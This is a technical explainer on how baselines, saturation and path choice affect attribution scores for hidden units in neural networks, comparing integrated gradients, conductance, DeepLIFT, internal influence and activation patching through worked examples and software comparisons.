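# Baselines and saturation when attributing a network's output to hidden units

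## What it means to credit a hidden unit

Attribution methods divide the output of a neural network among the things that produced it. Most of the literature is about inputs, such as the pixels that led an image classifier to the label "goldfinch" or the words that led a sentiment model to mark a review as negative. The same methods can be applied to the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. Explaining how the network arrives at an answer requires finding out which of those numbers mattered, and how much.

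A network F maps an input x to a single number, usually the score for one answer. Cutting the network at some layer splits it into H, which turns the input into that layer's activations, and G, which turns those activations into the output, so F(x) = G(H(x)). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses this split to extend input attribution to the interior of a network. The split works only if everything that gets from input to output crosses the cut. Many networks have skip connections that carry signals around a layer, so H's output must also include those signals.

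A hidden unit is any component inside the network that gets a score. The smallest common choice is a neuron, which holds one number, a weighted sum of activations from the layer below, usually passed through a function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In image networks, a filter applies one small pattern detector at every position, so it holds a grid of numbers. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, scored each filter by adding up the scores of its neurons, and had 5,484 filters to rank in one image classifier. In language models, a common unit is the attention head, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector for each token. Scoring finer units takes more computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in the language model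 Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token.

### Compared with what?

Suppose the output is 3h + 2 and the hidden unit h has an activation of 5. Compared with an activation of 0, the unit added 15 to the output. Compared with 4 it added 3, and compared with 6 it subtracted 3. All three answers are correct, and how much the unit mattered is undefined without a comparison value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened in its absence. The baseline represents that absence. For image classifiers they suggest a black image, on which the network's score is close to zero.

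Absence is hard to define even for inputs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a thought experiment in which a medical model takes blood sugar as one of its inputs and the baseline is all zeros. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but for a patient with that reading the input equals its baseline, so it gets no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

Choosing a baseline is harder still for hidden units, because nobody can see what an activation of zero stands for. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Its main experiments still set components to zero, then repeat the test with average activations. Lundstrom and colleagues defend zero for ReLU layers, arguing that a ReLU at zero encodes the absence of its feature. That argument is reasonable for a ReLU neuron, but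 it does not apply to an attention head, whose output vector has no obvious "off" position.

### Gradients and averages of gradients

The crudest score for a hidden unit is its activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so this score cannot show that the neuron lowered the output. The gradient, ∂G/∂h, can show this, because it measures how the output G changes when the unit's activation h changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, a score called gradient × activation, estimates how much the output would fall if h dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

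Gradient × activation scores often don't add up to the output they are meant to explain. Let G(h) = max(h − 1, 0) and let h be 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so gradient × activation is 1.1, eleven times the output. The score can also be too low because of saturation, where the output barely responds to small changes in a unit although large changes may matter. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but is flat from x = 1 onward, so the gradient at 2 is zero and x gets no credit for the rise.

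Integrated gradients, the method they introduced in the same paper, replaces the single slope with an average of slopes. Start at the baseline x′, move in a straight line to the actual point x, take the gradient at every point on the way, and multiply the average by the distance that variable travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual point. In practice, a computer approximates the integral using gradients at roughly 20 to 300 points. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is ½. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole rise. To score hidden units this way, one can replace F with G and the two inputs with two activation vectors.

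Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a two-variable case by hand in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Let F = x₁·x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the actual point at (1, 1). The straight line between them passes through the points (α, α), for α between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line, so its average is ½. Multiplying that average by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives x₁ a score of ½, and x₂ gets the same score. Multiplying each variable by its gradient at (1, 1) would have given each a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is 1.

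The two halves add up to F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) because of a property called completeness, which means that the scores always sum to the output at the actual point minus the output at the baseline. This follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output's rate of change equals a sum with one term per variable, and each term is that variable's gradient times its own rate of change. Integrating this equation gives the total change in output on the left and the sum of the variables' scores on the right. Completeness also provides a check on the computation, since if the computed scores don't sum to the total, more points are needed along the line.

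Nothing in that proof needs the line to be straight. A path method allows any smooth or piecewise smooth curve γ from the baseline to the actual point, and scores each variable by

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × (dγᵢ/dα) dα

Every such curve gives a complete set of scores, but the split between variables can differ entirely from one curve to another. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can go through (1, 0), raising x₁ first and then x₂. While x₁ moves, x₂ is still 0, so the gradient for x₁ is 0 and x₁ gets no credit. When x₂ then moves, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ gets the full credit of 1. If x₂ is raised first, x₁ gets all the credit instead.

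Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by appealing to symmetry. The two variables play the same part in the product and start and end at the same values, so they ought to get the same score. Averaging over both corner routes also gives them equal scores, but the two methods can disagree on other functions. For min(x₁, x₂), from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to x₁, while the average over corner routes gives each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

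*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, claims that path methods are the only methods that satisfy a short list of requirements. That claim was wrong as stated. Lundstrom and colleagues traced it to a theorem about cost sharing, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost, and built a counterexample from a path on which a variable doubles back. They recovered a version of the result by also requiring that no variable get a negative score if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the actual point. Paths that double back matter in practice for hidden units, whose activations can rise and fall while the input moves steadily in one direction. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance, the part of the integrated-gradients total that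 flows through a hidden unit, follows the path those activations trace.

### Replacing an activation and watching the output

A researcher can also ablate the unit instead of using gradients. This means replacing its activation with a fixed value (most simply zero) or a sampled one, recomputing the later layers, and recording how the output changes.

Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component could disturb the answer for many reasons, because its activation may reflect that the sentence is in English or states a fact, as well as which landmark it names. Patching instead takes the component's activation from a run on "The Louvre is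 in" and inserts it into the Colosseum run. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so if the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" shift, the component carries information that depends on the landmark. The second sentence serves as a baseline chosen by the researcher, and patching from an Italian version of the original sentence would instead identify components that handle language.

The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose both units in the earlier product are 1 on the original input and 0 on a second input. Changing either unit to 0 in the original run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both units look necessary. Changing either unit to 1 in the second run leaves the output at 0, because its partner is still 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an AND gate and warn that the two directions of patching are not symmetric.

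Write M for the output score as a function of one unit's activation, a for its activation in the run under study and a′ for the replacement. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a), and each unit needs its own run of the network. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a gradient, here in the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, with the replacement written out:

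(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

For a unit with several numbers, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. Nanda introduced the technique in *Attribution Patching* for its speed. Two forward passes (ordinary runs of the network) and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) give an estimate for every unit at once. He estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times when scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

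The estimate takes less compute than measuring effects directly, but it is less accurate. Nanda found it decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for the residual stream, the running total that all layers of a language model read from and add to. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested it on GPT-2 and found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. The estimate can be much worse. For π0.5, one of two robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with the measured effects, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of this work is a search for circuits, which are collections of components that together are responsible for a particular behaviour of a model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated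 Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used the estimate for that search and got better results than existing automated methods.

### Three choices in every score

Each of these scores depends on a baseline activation, on a path from there to the actual activation, and on where along the path the gradients are taken. Some methods leave these choices to the researcher, and others fix them implicitly. Gradient × activation, for example, implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Attribution patching has an explicit baseline, but the gradient can be taken at either end of the path. Nanda patches into the run on the altered prompt and takes the gradient there, while Kramár and colleagues patch into the original run and take the gradient there. Ablation also fits this description, because the exact change in output equals the integral of the gradient along a line on which only the ablated unit's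 activation changes, by the same calculus that proves completeness.

For the product h₁·h₂, with both units at 1, the credit each unit receives depends heavily on how credit is defined. The ablation row gives the drop in output from ablating each unit, and the attribution-patching row gives the estimated gain from patching each unit into the baseline run.

| Score | Baseline | Path | Source of the gradients | h₁ | h₂ |
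|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | (0, 0), unstated | straight | actual point only | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching into the baseline run | (0, 0) | straight | baseline only | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | straight | whole line | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | straight | whole line | 0 | 1 |
| Path method | (0, 0) | h₁ first, then h₂ | whole path | 0 | 1 |
| Zero ablation, one unit at a time | 0 for that unit, 1 for the other | that unit alone | none needed | 1 | 1 |

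No row contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and ask researchers to report those assumptions with the scores. The integrated gradients result of ½ and ½ is the only one here that treats the two units alike and adds up to the output, but it still depends on (0, 0) being a sensible starting point.

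## What an input baseline implies for hidden activations

The starting point (0, 0) was easy to set for the product h₁·h₂ because its two units had no layers below them. In a full network, researchers usually choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and the layers below the cut turn it into hidden activations. These activations, H(x′), are the implied hidden baseline, and they are almost never all zero, even when the input is blank.

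### Why units are active on a blank input

Biases are the simplest reason that an all-zero input can produce non-zero hidden activations. A neuron adds a constant, its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. If every input is zero, only the bias remains, so a first-layer ReLU neuron with a bias of 0.5 has an activation of 0.5. Second-layer neurons then receive non-zero inputs and add their own biases, and the same happens in later layers.

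Normalisation has a similar effect. Many image classifiers rescale each pixel before the first layer by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a measure of spread. With an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25, a black pixel becomes −2. An array of zeros supplied after that step is a flat picture in the average colour, not a black one. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses zeros if the user gives no baseline, so whether the default baseline is black or grey depends on where the rescaling happens. Normalisation layers deeper in the network usually also add learned constants, which act like biases.

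Some units respond to the absence of something. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation that turns it on when the concept is missing. In their example, a dog classifier treats the absence of other breeds' snouts as added evidence for "Irish setter". A black image contains no snouts. If the positive source is a bias, the neuron is fully active on the black image. If the source is a detector for setter fur, the neuron is inactive, because the fur is missing too.

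In language models, the usual counterpart of a black image is a zero embedding, a vector of zeros in place of a token's usual vector. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models which predict one token after another never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as an absence of information. Its own model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it learned to treat the mask token as a missing word. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, use the mask token as a baseline for the same reason. The mask token is a better-motivated baseline than a zero embedding, but it doesn't make the hidden units inactive either, because a model trained this way computes a prediction at every masked position.

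The implied baseline for a hidden layer is its activations when the network runs on x′, so finding it takes one extra forward pass. These activations show which units are already active at the baseline, and comparing them with the activations on the actual input shows whether each unit rose, fell or stayed the same. The baseline output F(x′) should also be recorded, since completeness depends on it.

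A network's output on a baseline input can be far from zero. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed a black image to DETR, an object-detection model, and it still produced bounding boxes and class scores. Sundararajan and colleagues had advised choosing a baseline whose output is near zero. Cui and Fan reply that this is easy for classifiers, whose final step pushes most class probabilities towards zero, but not for a model that outputs box coordinates. They let the researcher pick any reasonable baseline input and explain the difference between its output and the actual input's output. This is sound, provided the researcher reports that difference and doesn't present the attribution scores as an account of the whole output.

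### A worked example

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

H₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5), H₂ = ReLU(1 − x), G = H₁ − H₂

The baseline input is 0 and the actual input is 1. H₁ has a positive bias and H₂ responds to the absence of x, so both are active at the baseline, and the implied hidden baseline is (0.5, 1). G subtracts H₂ from H₁, so its gradient is +1 with respect to H₁ and −1 with respect to H₂ everywhere. Each unit's score is this gradient times the unit's change in activation from the baseline.

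| | At x′ = 0 | At x = 1 | Score from the implied baseline | Score from zero activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| H₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output, or sum of scores | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

At the input baseline, H₂ lowers the output by 1. When x rises to 1, H₂ switches off and the output rises by 1 as a result, which is half of the total rise. Scoring from zero activations instead gives H₂ no credit for this, because its baseline and final activations are then both zero. It also gives H₁ an extra 0.5 for activation it already had before x changed.

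Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. The first pair adds up to 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and the second adds up to 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, since G is 0 when both units are 0. A wrong hidden baseline therefore can't be detected by checking completeness. Someone who wants to know why the output rose as x went from 0 to 1 needs the scores 1 and 1. The scores 1.5 and 0 are appropriate for a different question, which is how much each unit currently adds to the output.

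No input to this network gives zero activations in both units, because H₁ is zero only if x is at most −0.5 and H₂ is zero only if x is at least 1. Cui and Fan raise the same complaint about ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors that implicitly compares a layer's features with an all-zero grid. They point out that nobody can identify a clear and unique input image that would produce that grid, so the scores have no definite meaning as a comparison between images. This matters little in the worked example, because G is linear. In a deep network, activations that no input produces may make later layers behave in ways that tell us little about how they normally work.

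The implied baseline can also change without any change in what the network computes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this by adding a constant to every input of a model built to be unaffected by the shift. Suppose the small network receives u = x + 1 instead of x, and its biases are adjusted to compensate. The actual input is now u = 2, and the hidden activations and output are the same as before. But a baseline of u = 0 now corresponds to x = −1, where the hidden activations are (0, 2), so the scores become 1.5 and 2. Shifting the baseline with the data, to u = 1, restores the scores of 1 and 1.

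### The hidden baseline in each method

Gradient × activation always uses a baseline of zero, so choosing a black image, a blurred image or a mask token does not change its scores. In the worked example, it gives 1.5 and 0. When these scores are compared with scores computed from a black image, both the method and the baseline differ.

DeepLIFT makes the implied baseline explicit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, define a neuron's reference activation as its activation on a reference input. If a neuron computes f from its inputs i₁, i₂ and so on, its reference activation is

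f(i₁⁰, i₂⁰, …)

where the superscript marks each input's own reference value. One forward pass on the reference input supplies all of these numbers, layer by layer, and together they are H(x′).

DeepLIFT then works with differences from reference. For a step such as a ReLU, its simplest rule divides the change in the step's output by the change in the step's input, and uses this ratio where ordinary backpropagation would use the slope. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(h − 1), and h goes from a reference activation of 0.5 to an actual activation of 3. The output goes from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Multiplying this by the change in h gives h a score of 2, the whole change in the output. Gradient × activation would give 3. DeepLIFT multiplies the ratios from layer to layer, as the chain rule does with slopes, to carry the scores back through the network. In the worked example, this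 gives both units a score of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues applied DeepLIFT to hidden units in their 2018 paper, using a black image as the reference for a classifier of handwritten digits.

Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) recommend choosing the reference by deciding what to measure differences against. For the digits, they used black because it is the background. For DNA sequences, they tried a reference that held the average frequency of each letter at every position (0.3 for A, 0.2 for C, 0.2 for G and 0.3 for T). A real sequence has only one letter at each position, so the resulting reference activations describe the network's response to a blend that no real sequence contains. They also tried shuffling the letters of the original sequence several times, scoring against each shuffled copy and averaging the scores. Each copy is a possible sequence, though not necessarily one that occurs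 in nature.

### Influence without a hidden baseline

Internal influence drops the difference in activation altogether. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, score unit j by its average gradient over a set of inputs:

χⱼ = ∫ ∂G/∂hⱼ (H(x)) P(x) dx

P, the distribution of interest, specifies the inputs the explanation is about. If P is a single image, the score is the ordinary gradient. If P covers all images of cats, the score describes how the network responds to images of cats in general. P can also be uniform along the line from a baseline input to the actual input, which comes close to integrated gradients. The baseline then affects where the gradients are computed, but the score still isn't multiplied by the change in the unit's activation.

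The quantity of interest is the number to explain, and it serves as the output F here. It can be the score for one class or the difference between two scores. Leino and colleagues used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible" in the image classifier VGG16, and the most influential filter in one layer picked out the region around the car's hard top. Lu and colleagues used the score for "is" minus the score for "are" to study how the language model BERT makes a verb agree with its subject. Unlike setting a baseline input, taking a difference removes whatever raises both scores equally.

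Leino and colleagues prove that the gradient averaged over a distribution P of inputs is the only input score that satisfies three conditions. First, in a linear model, an input's score must equal its coefficient. Second, if two models have the same gradients for an input everywhere in P, they must give that input the same score. Third, a mixture of two distributions must give the matching mixture of scores. The main motivation is behind the second condition. Networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, so the score should depend only on inputs that P contains. A set of real photographs meets this aim, unlike a series of half-faded images leading to a black one. Two further conditions extend the result to hidden units.

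Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a layer has a single unit, H = −x, and the network's output is G = H. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, and only H can account for the fall. But the gradient of G with respect to H is +1 everywhere, so the internal influence is +1 whichever inputs it is averaged over. Conductance gives −1 because it includes the change in H.

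Leino and colleagues reply that attribution, the amount of the output that a unit accounts for, is different from influence, which is how sensitive the output is to the unit. In the example, raising H would raise the output, and +1 correctly measures that influence. They see no reason why a sensitivity measure should satisfy completeness. They add that in the theory of voting power, where similar scores measure how much each voter matters, one established index satisfies completeness and another doesn't, and the right choice between them depends on how independent the voters are.

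The reply successfully defends the definition, but it doesn't justify reading the scores as contributions. In the worked example, H₁ has an influence of +1 and H₂ has an influence of −1 over inputs from 0 to 1. H₂ accounted for half of the output's rise by switching off, but a reader could conclude from its negative score that it lowered the output.

Ranking units by influence is also difficult because the score depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing a unit's activation by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the unit's influence ten times larger. The unit's contribution stays the same because the change in its activation is ten times smaller. Shrikumar and colleagues say internal influence can perform poorly because it does not account for the scale of the activations.

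Influence can still find useful units. Leino and colleagues kept only the VGG16 units with the most positive and most negative influence for a class, set the rest of the layer to zero, and used the result as a detector for that class. For "chainsaw", the detector found 71% of true examples, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% when they chose units by activation. None of the three versions made false detections in this test. Sensitivity was enough to identify units useful for detecting the class, although the test itself uses zero as the baseline activation for every unit it removes.

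Software can blur the distinction. TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, the documentation of another explanation library, describes a default option that multiplies the gradient by the activation to turn influence into attribution. For H = −x this corrects the sign, because the activation is −1. But multiplying by the activation measures change from zero rather than from the implied baseline, so H₂ again scores 0, as it does under gradient × activation.

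| Method | Hidden baseline | H₁ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, reference input 0 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Internal influence, inputs from 0 to 1 | none | 1 | −1 |
| Internal influence × activation | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |

### Units that match their baseline

Black pixels get no credit against a black baseline, even if they make up the object in the picture. Similarly, a hidden unit with the same activation on x′ and x gets a score of zero under DeepLIFT's basic rules or along a straight hidden path, however much the output depends on it. Conductance can give such a unit a nonzero score if its activation changes along the path and then returns. A person can see in a picture that the black parts of a killer whale aren't highlighted, but can't check hidden units this way, which is a good reason to keep the list of units active at the baseline.

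Units that encode the absence of a feature are especially likely to get no credit when the baseline is a black image. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the strength of a spaniel's snout in the image, and adds its activation to the score for "Irish setter". On both a photograph of a setter and a black image, s is 0 and the activation is 1, so the unit gets zero credit with the black image as the baseline. If the baseline is instead a photograph of a spaniel with s = 1, the unit's baseline activation is 0 and it gets a credit of 1. Hesse and colleagues address the same problem for input scores by explaining the "setter" output on pictures of other breeds, where the snout is present and can receive a negative score.

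Some of the largest activations in language models fall into the blind spot too. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few very large activations that vary little between inputs, relative to their size. Its experiments on two LLaMA2 models replaced these activations with fixed values. According to the summary in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting them to zero severely damages the model, while setting them to their average does no significant harm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these activations produce near-constant hidden states that work like built-in parameters of the model. If the baseline is another ordinary text, such an activation hardly changes, so it scores close to zero and does not explain why the two texts get different answers. If the baseline is zero activations,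 its score can be very large, which reflects the model's dependence on it.

Filling in a score that one baseline misses can mix incompatible baselines. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) trace how tokens contribute to one another within a layer of BERT. Their attention baseline sets every token's vector to that of the token under study, so this token's contribution to itself is always zero. They estimate the missing score from a second run with a zero baseline, or from the attention weights, and rescale the scores to restore completeness. The resulting scores add up correctly but no longer correspond to a single comparison. For the next part of the layer, they deliberately used the implied baseline, which is the attention output at the start of the path. It agreed with scores for the whole layer about as well as a zero baseline did, while changing the attention baseline made a much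 bigger difference. The choice of hidden baseline therefore doesn't always change the result, but finding out requires testing more than one.

### Averaging over several baseline inputs

Pixel scores can be quite sensitive to the choice of a single baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a benchmark on which higher scores are better. The method scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture.

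One response is to use many baselines. Expected gradients, the method of *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), repeatedly draws a baseline from the training data and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the input's difference from the baseline, and averages the results. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Each baseline input implies its own baseline activation for each hidden unit, so a unit whose activation matches one of these can still differ from the others.

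Averaging the scores from several baselines can give a different result from averaging the baseline inputs first. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends scoring against each baseline separately and then averaging, and notes that using the mean input as a single baseline is equivalent for linear models. In the worked example, let the actual input stay at 1 and the two baselines be 0 and 2. Against the baseline of 0, H₁ and H₂ each score 1, as before. At an input of 2, the hidden activations are (2.5, 0), so against that baseline H₁ scores −1 and H₂ scores 0. The average scores are 0 for H₁ and ½ for H₂, which add up to the output of 1.5 minus the average baseline output of 1. The mean of the two baselines is 1, the same as the actual input, so using it as the baseline would give both units a score of zero.

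Averaging over baselines can also hide a unit's effect. H₁ raised the output by 1 in one comparison and lowered it by 1 in the other, so its average is 0. Reporting the spread of scores across baselines, as well as the mean, would distinguish such a unit from one that had no effect. Averaging takes more computation too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients were further from satisfying completeness than integrated gradients with one baseline.

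Averaging over baselines still requires choosing them. A massive activation that is nearly the same on every text gets a score near zero, however many texts go into the average. For the unit that detects a missing spaniel snout, the score depends on how often the snout appears among the baselines. If one training image in a hundred shows it at full strength and the rest lack it, the unit's average score is 0.01. If the baselines are all pictures of dogs and half show the snout, the score is 0.5.

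## Choosing the path between baseline and actual activations

The baseline input x′ and the actual input x determine where a path through the hidden layer starts and ends, but not the route it takes. Conductance uses the route the network produces when the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. A straight hidden path skips the lower layers and interpolates directly between the two activation vectors. Both paths satisfy completeness, but they can give the same unit very different scores.

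### From integrated gradients to conductance

The integrated-gradients score of input i is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient evaluated along the line x′ + α(x − x′). If every signal passes through the hidden layer, an input can affect the output only by changing hidden units. The chain rule therefore turns its gradient into a sum over those units:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Substituting this sum into the score splits it into one piece per hidden unit. The piece that flows from input i through unit j is

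Condᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

Dhamdhere and colleagues call this the conductance of unit j for input i. The unit's score is its total conductance, the sum of these values over all inputs.

For example, let H₁ = x₁ + x₂, H₂ = x₂ and G = H₁·H₂, and let the input move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At each α the hidden activations are (2α, α), so the gradient of G is α with respect to H₁ and 2α with respect to H₂. The pieces are:

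| | Through H₁ | Through H₂ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| Total conductance | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each row adds up to an input's integrated-gradients score, and each column adds up to a hidden unit's total conductance. Each set of totals adds up to 2, the rise in the output, so conductance inherits completeness from integrated gradients.

The individual pieces are also useful because they connect a unit to particular parts of the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for filters in a sentiment model that carried credit from the words "not good", and found three. They then searched about 4,000 sentences for ones in which these filters had high conductance. Most of the sentences they found contained a negation or a word that weakens a claim, with a few errors. Lundstrom and colleagues find the neurons responsible for the score of an image patch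 by adding up the pieces for that patch. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they set the top 1% of neurons for one light to zero, and the pixel scores moved to the other light.

### Conductance as a path integral

Calculating every piece takes a lot of compute. Backpropagation efficiently finds the gradients of one output with respect to many quantities, but filling in the table above requires the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to TensorFlow, and limited one of their experiments to 100 images because the computation scaled badly.

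Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the column totals don't require the individual pieces. Their derivation starts from the definition of total conductance:

Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

On the straight input line, input i has the value x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Its rate of change as α increases, dxᵢ/dα, is therefore xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This rate can replace the difference and move inside the integral, along with the sum. The factor ∂G/∂Hⱼ is the same for every input, so it can come out of the sum:

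Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × (Σᵢ ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα) dα

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the rate at which unit j's activation changes as α increases. This leaves

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × dHⱼ/dα dα

This is the general path-method formula with hidden activations in place of inputs. The path H(x′ + α(x − x′)) runs from the implied hidden baseline to the actual activations. The lower layers determine its shape, which is usually curved.

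To approximate the integral, Shrikumar and colleagues divide the input line into n equal steps. Write x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k steps, so x⁽⁰⁾ is the baseline and x⁽ⁿ⁾ is the actual input. The approximation is the Riemann sum

Condⱼ ≈ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ ∂F/∂Hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) × [Hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − Hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

At each step, the computer runs the network on a slightly changed input, finds how much each hidden activation has moved since the previous step, and multiplies that change by the gradient. One backward pass per step supplies the gradients for every unit in the layer, so the method takes about as long as ordinary integrated gradients. DeepLIFT is faster because it needs no interpolated inputs. In a test on handwritten digits, computing the sum over 10 steps took 564 seconds and DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, although Shrikumar and colleagues expected better batching to narrow the gap.

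### The straight hidden path

A straight hidden path has the same endpoints but treats the hidden activations as if they were the network's inputs. The score of unit j is

[Hⱼ(x) − Hⱼ(x′)] × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ dα

with the gradient evaluated at H(x′) + α(H(x) − H(x′)). The lower layers supply the two endpoints and play no further part.

The two methods agree if H is linear between the baseline and the actual input, because the induced curve is then a straight line. In the table above, the straight hidden path also gives H₁ and H₂ a score of 1 each. The methods also agree if all the hidden units change in proportion to one another, even at an uneven rate, because a path integral doesn't depend on how quickly the path is travelled. And if G is linear, every path gives the same scores. The methods can therefore disagree only if the hidden path bends and the layers after the hidden units are nonlinear,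 which is usually the case in deep networks.

### What the software interpolates

The names of these methods often cause confusion. Shrikumar and colleagues call their version of conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients". In Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the same name refers to a method that scores the inputs for their effect on one neuron's activation. It doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output. Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients, which has the most similar name, uses a straight path between the baseline and actual hidden activations.

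Alibi, Seldon's explanation library, has one integrated-gradients method for TensorFlow and Keras models, with an optional layer setting. Seldon's documentation page, *IntegratedGradients*, describes the result as integrated gradients for the elements of that layer but doesn't specify the path. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* shows that the library runs the baseline and the actual input as far as the chosen layer, then follows a straight line from the baseline activations to the actual ones.

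| Source | Name | Interpolates between | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrikumar and colleagues | Neuron Integrated Gradients | inputs | hidden units, by conductance |
| Captum | Layer Conductance | inputs | hidden units, by conductance |
| Captum | Layer Integrated Gradients | hidden activations | hidden units, by a straight hidden path |
| Seldon | IntegratedGradients with a layer | hidden activations | hidden units, by a straight hidden path |
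| Captum | Internal Influence | inputs | hidden units, by average gradient alone |
| Captum | Neuron Integrated Gradients | inputs | inputs, for their effect on one neuron |

Shrikumar and colleagues' derivation follows the induced curve through the hidden activations. A reader of the conference version of the conductance paper could easily think it follows a straight path, because the paper credits them with the idea of treating hidden activations as inputs and applying integrated gradients to those activations.

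For text models, Seldon recommends computing attributions at the embedding layer, where each token becomes a vector. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so a point halfway between two of them has no meaning, but a line between two embedding vectors is easy to compute. The usual way to apply integrated gradients to text is to follow a straight line from the baseline embeddings to the actual ones.

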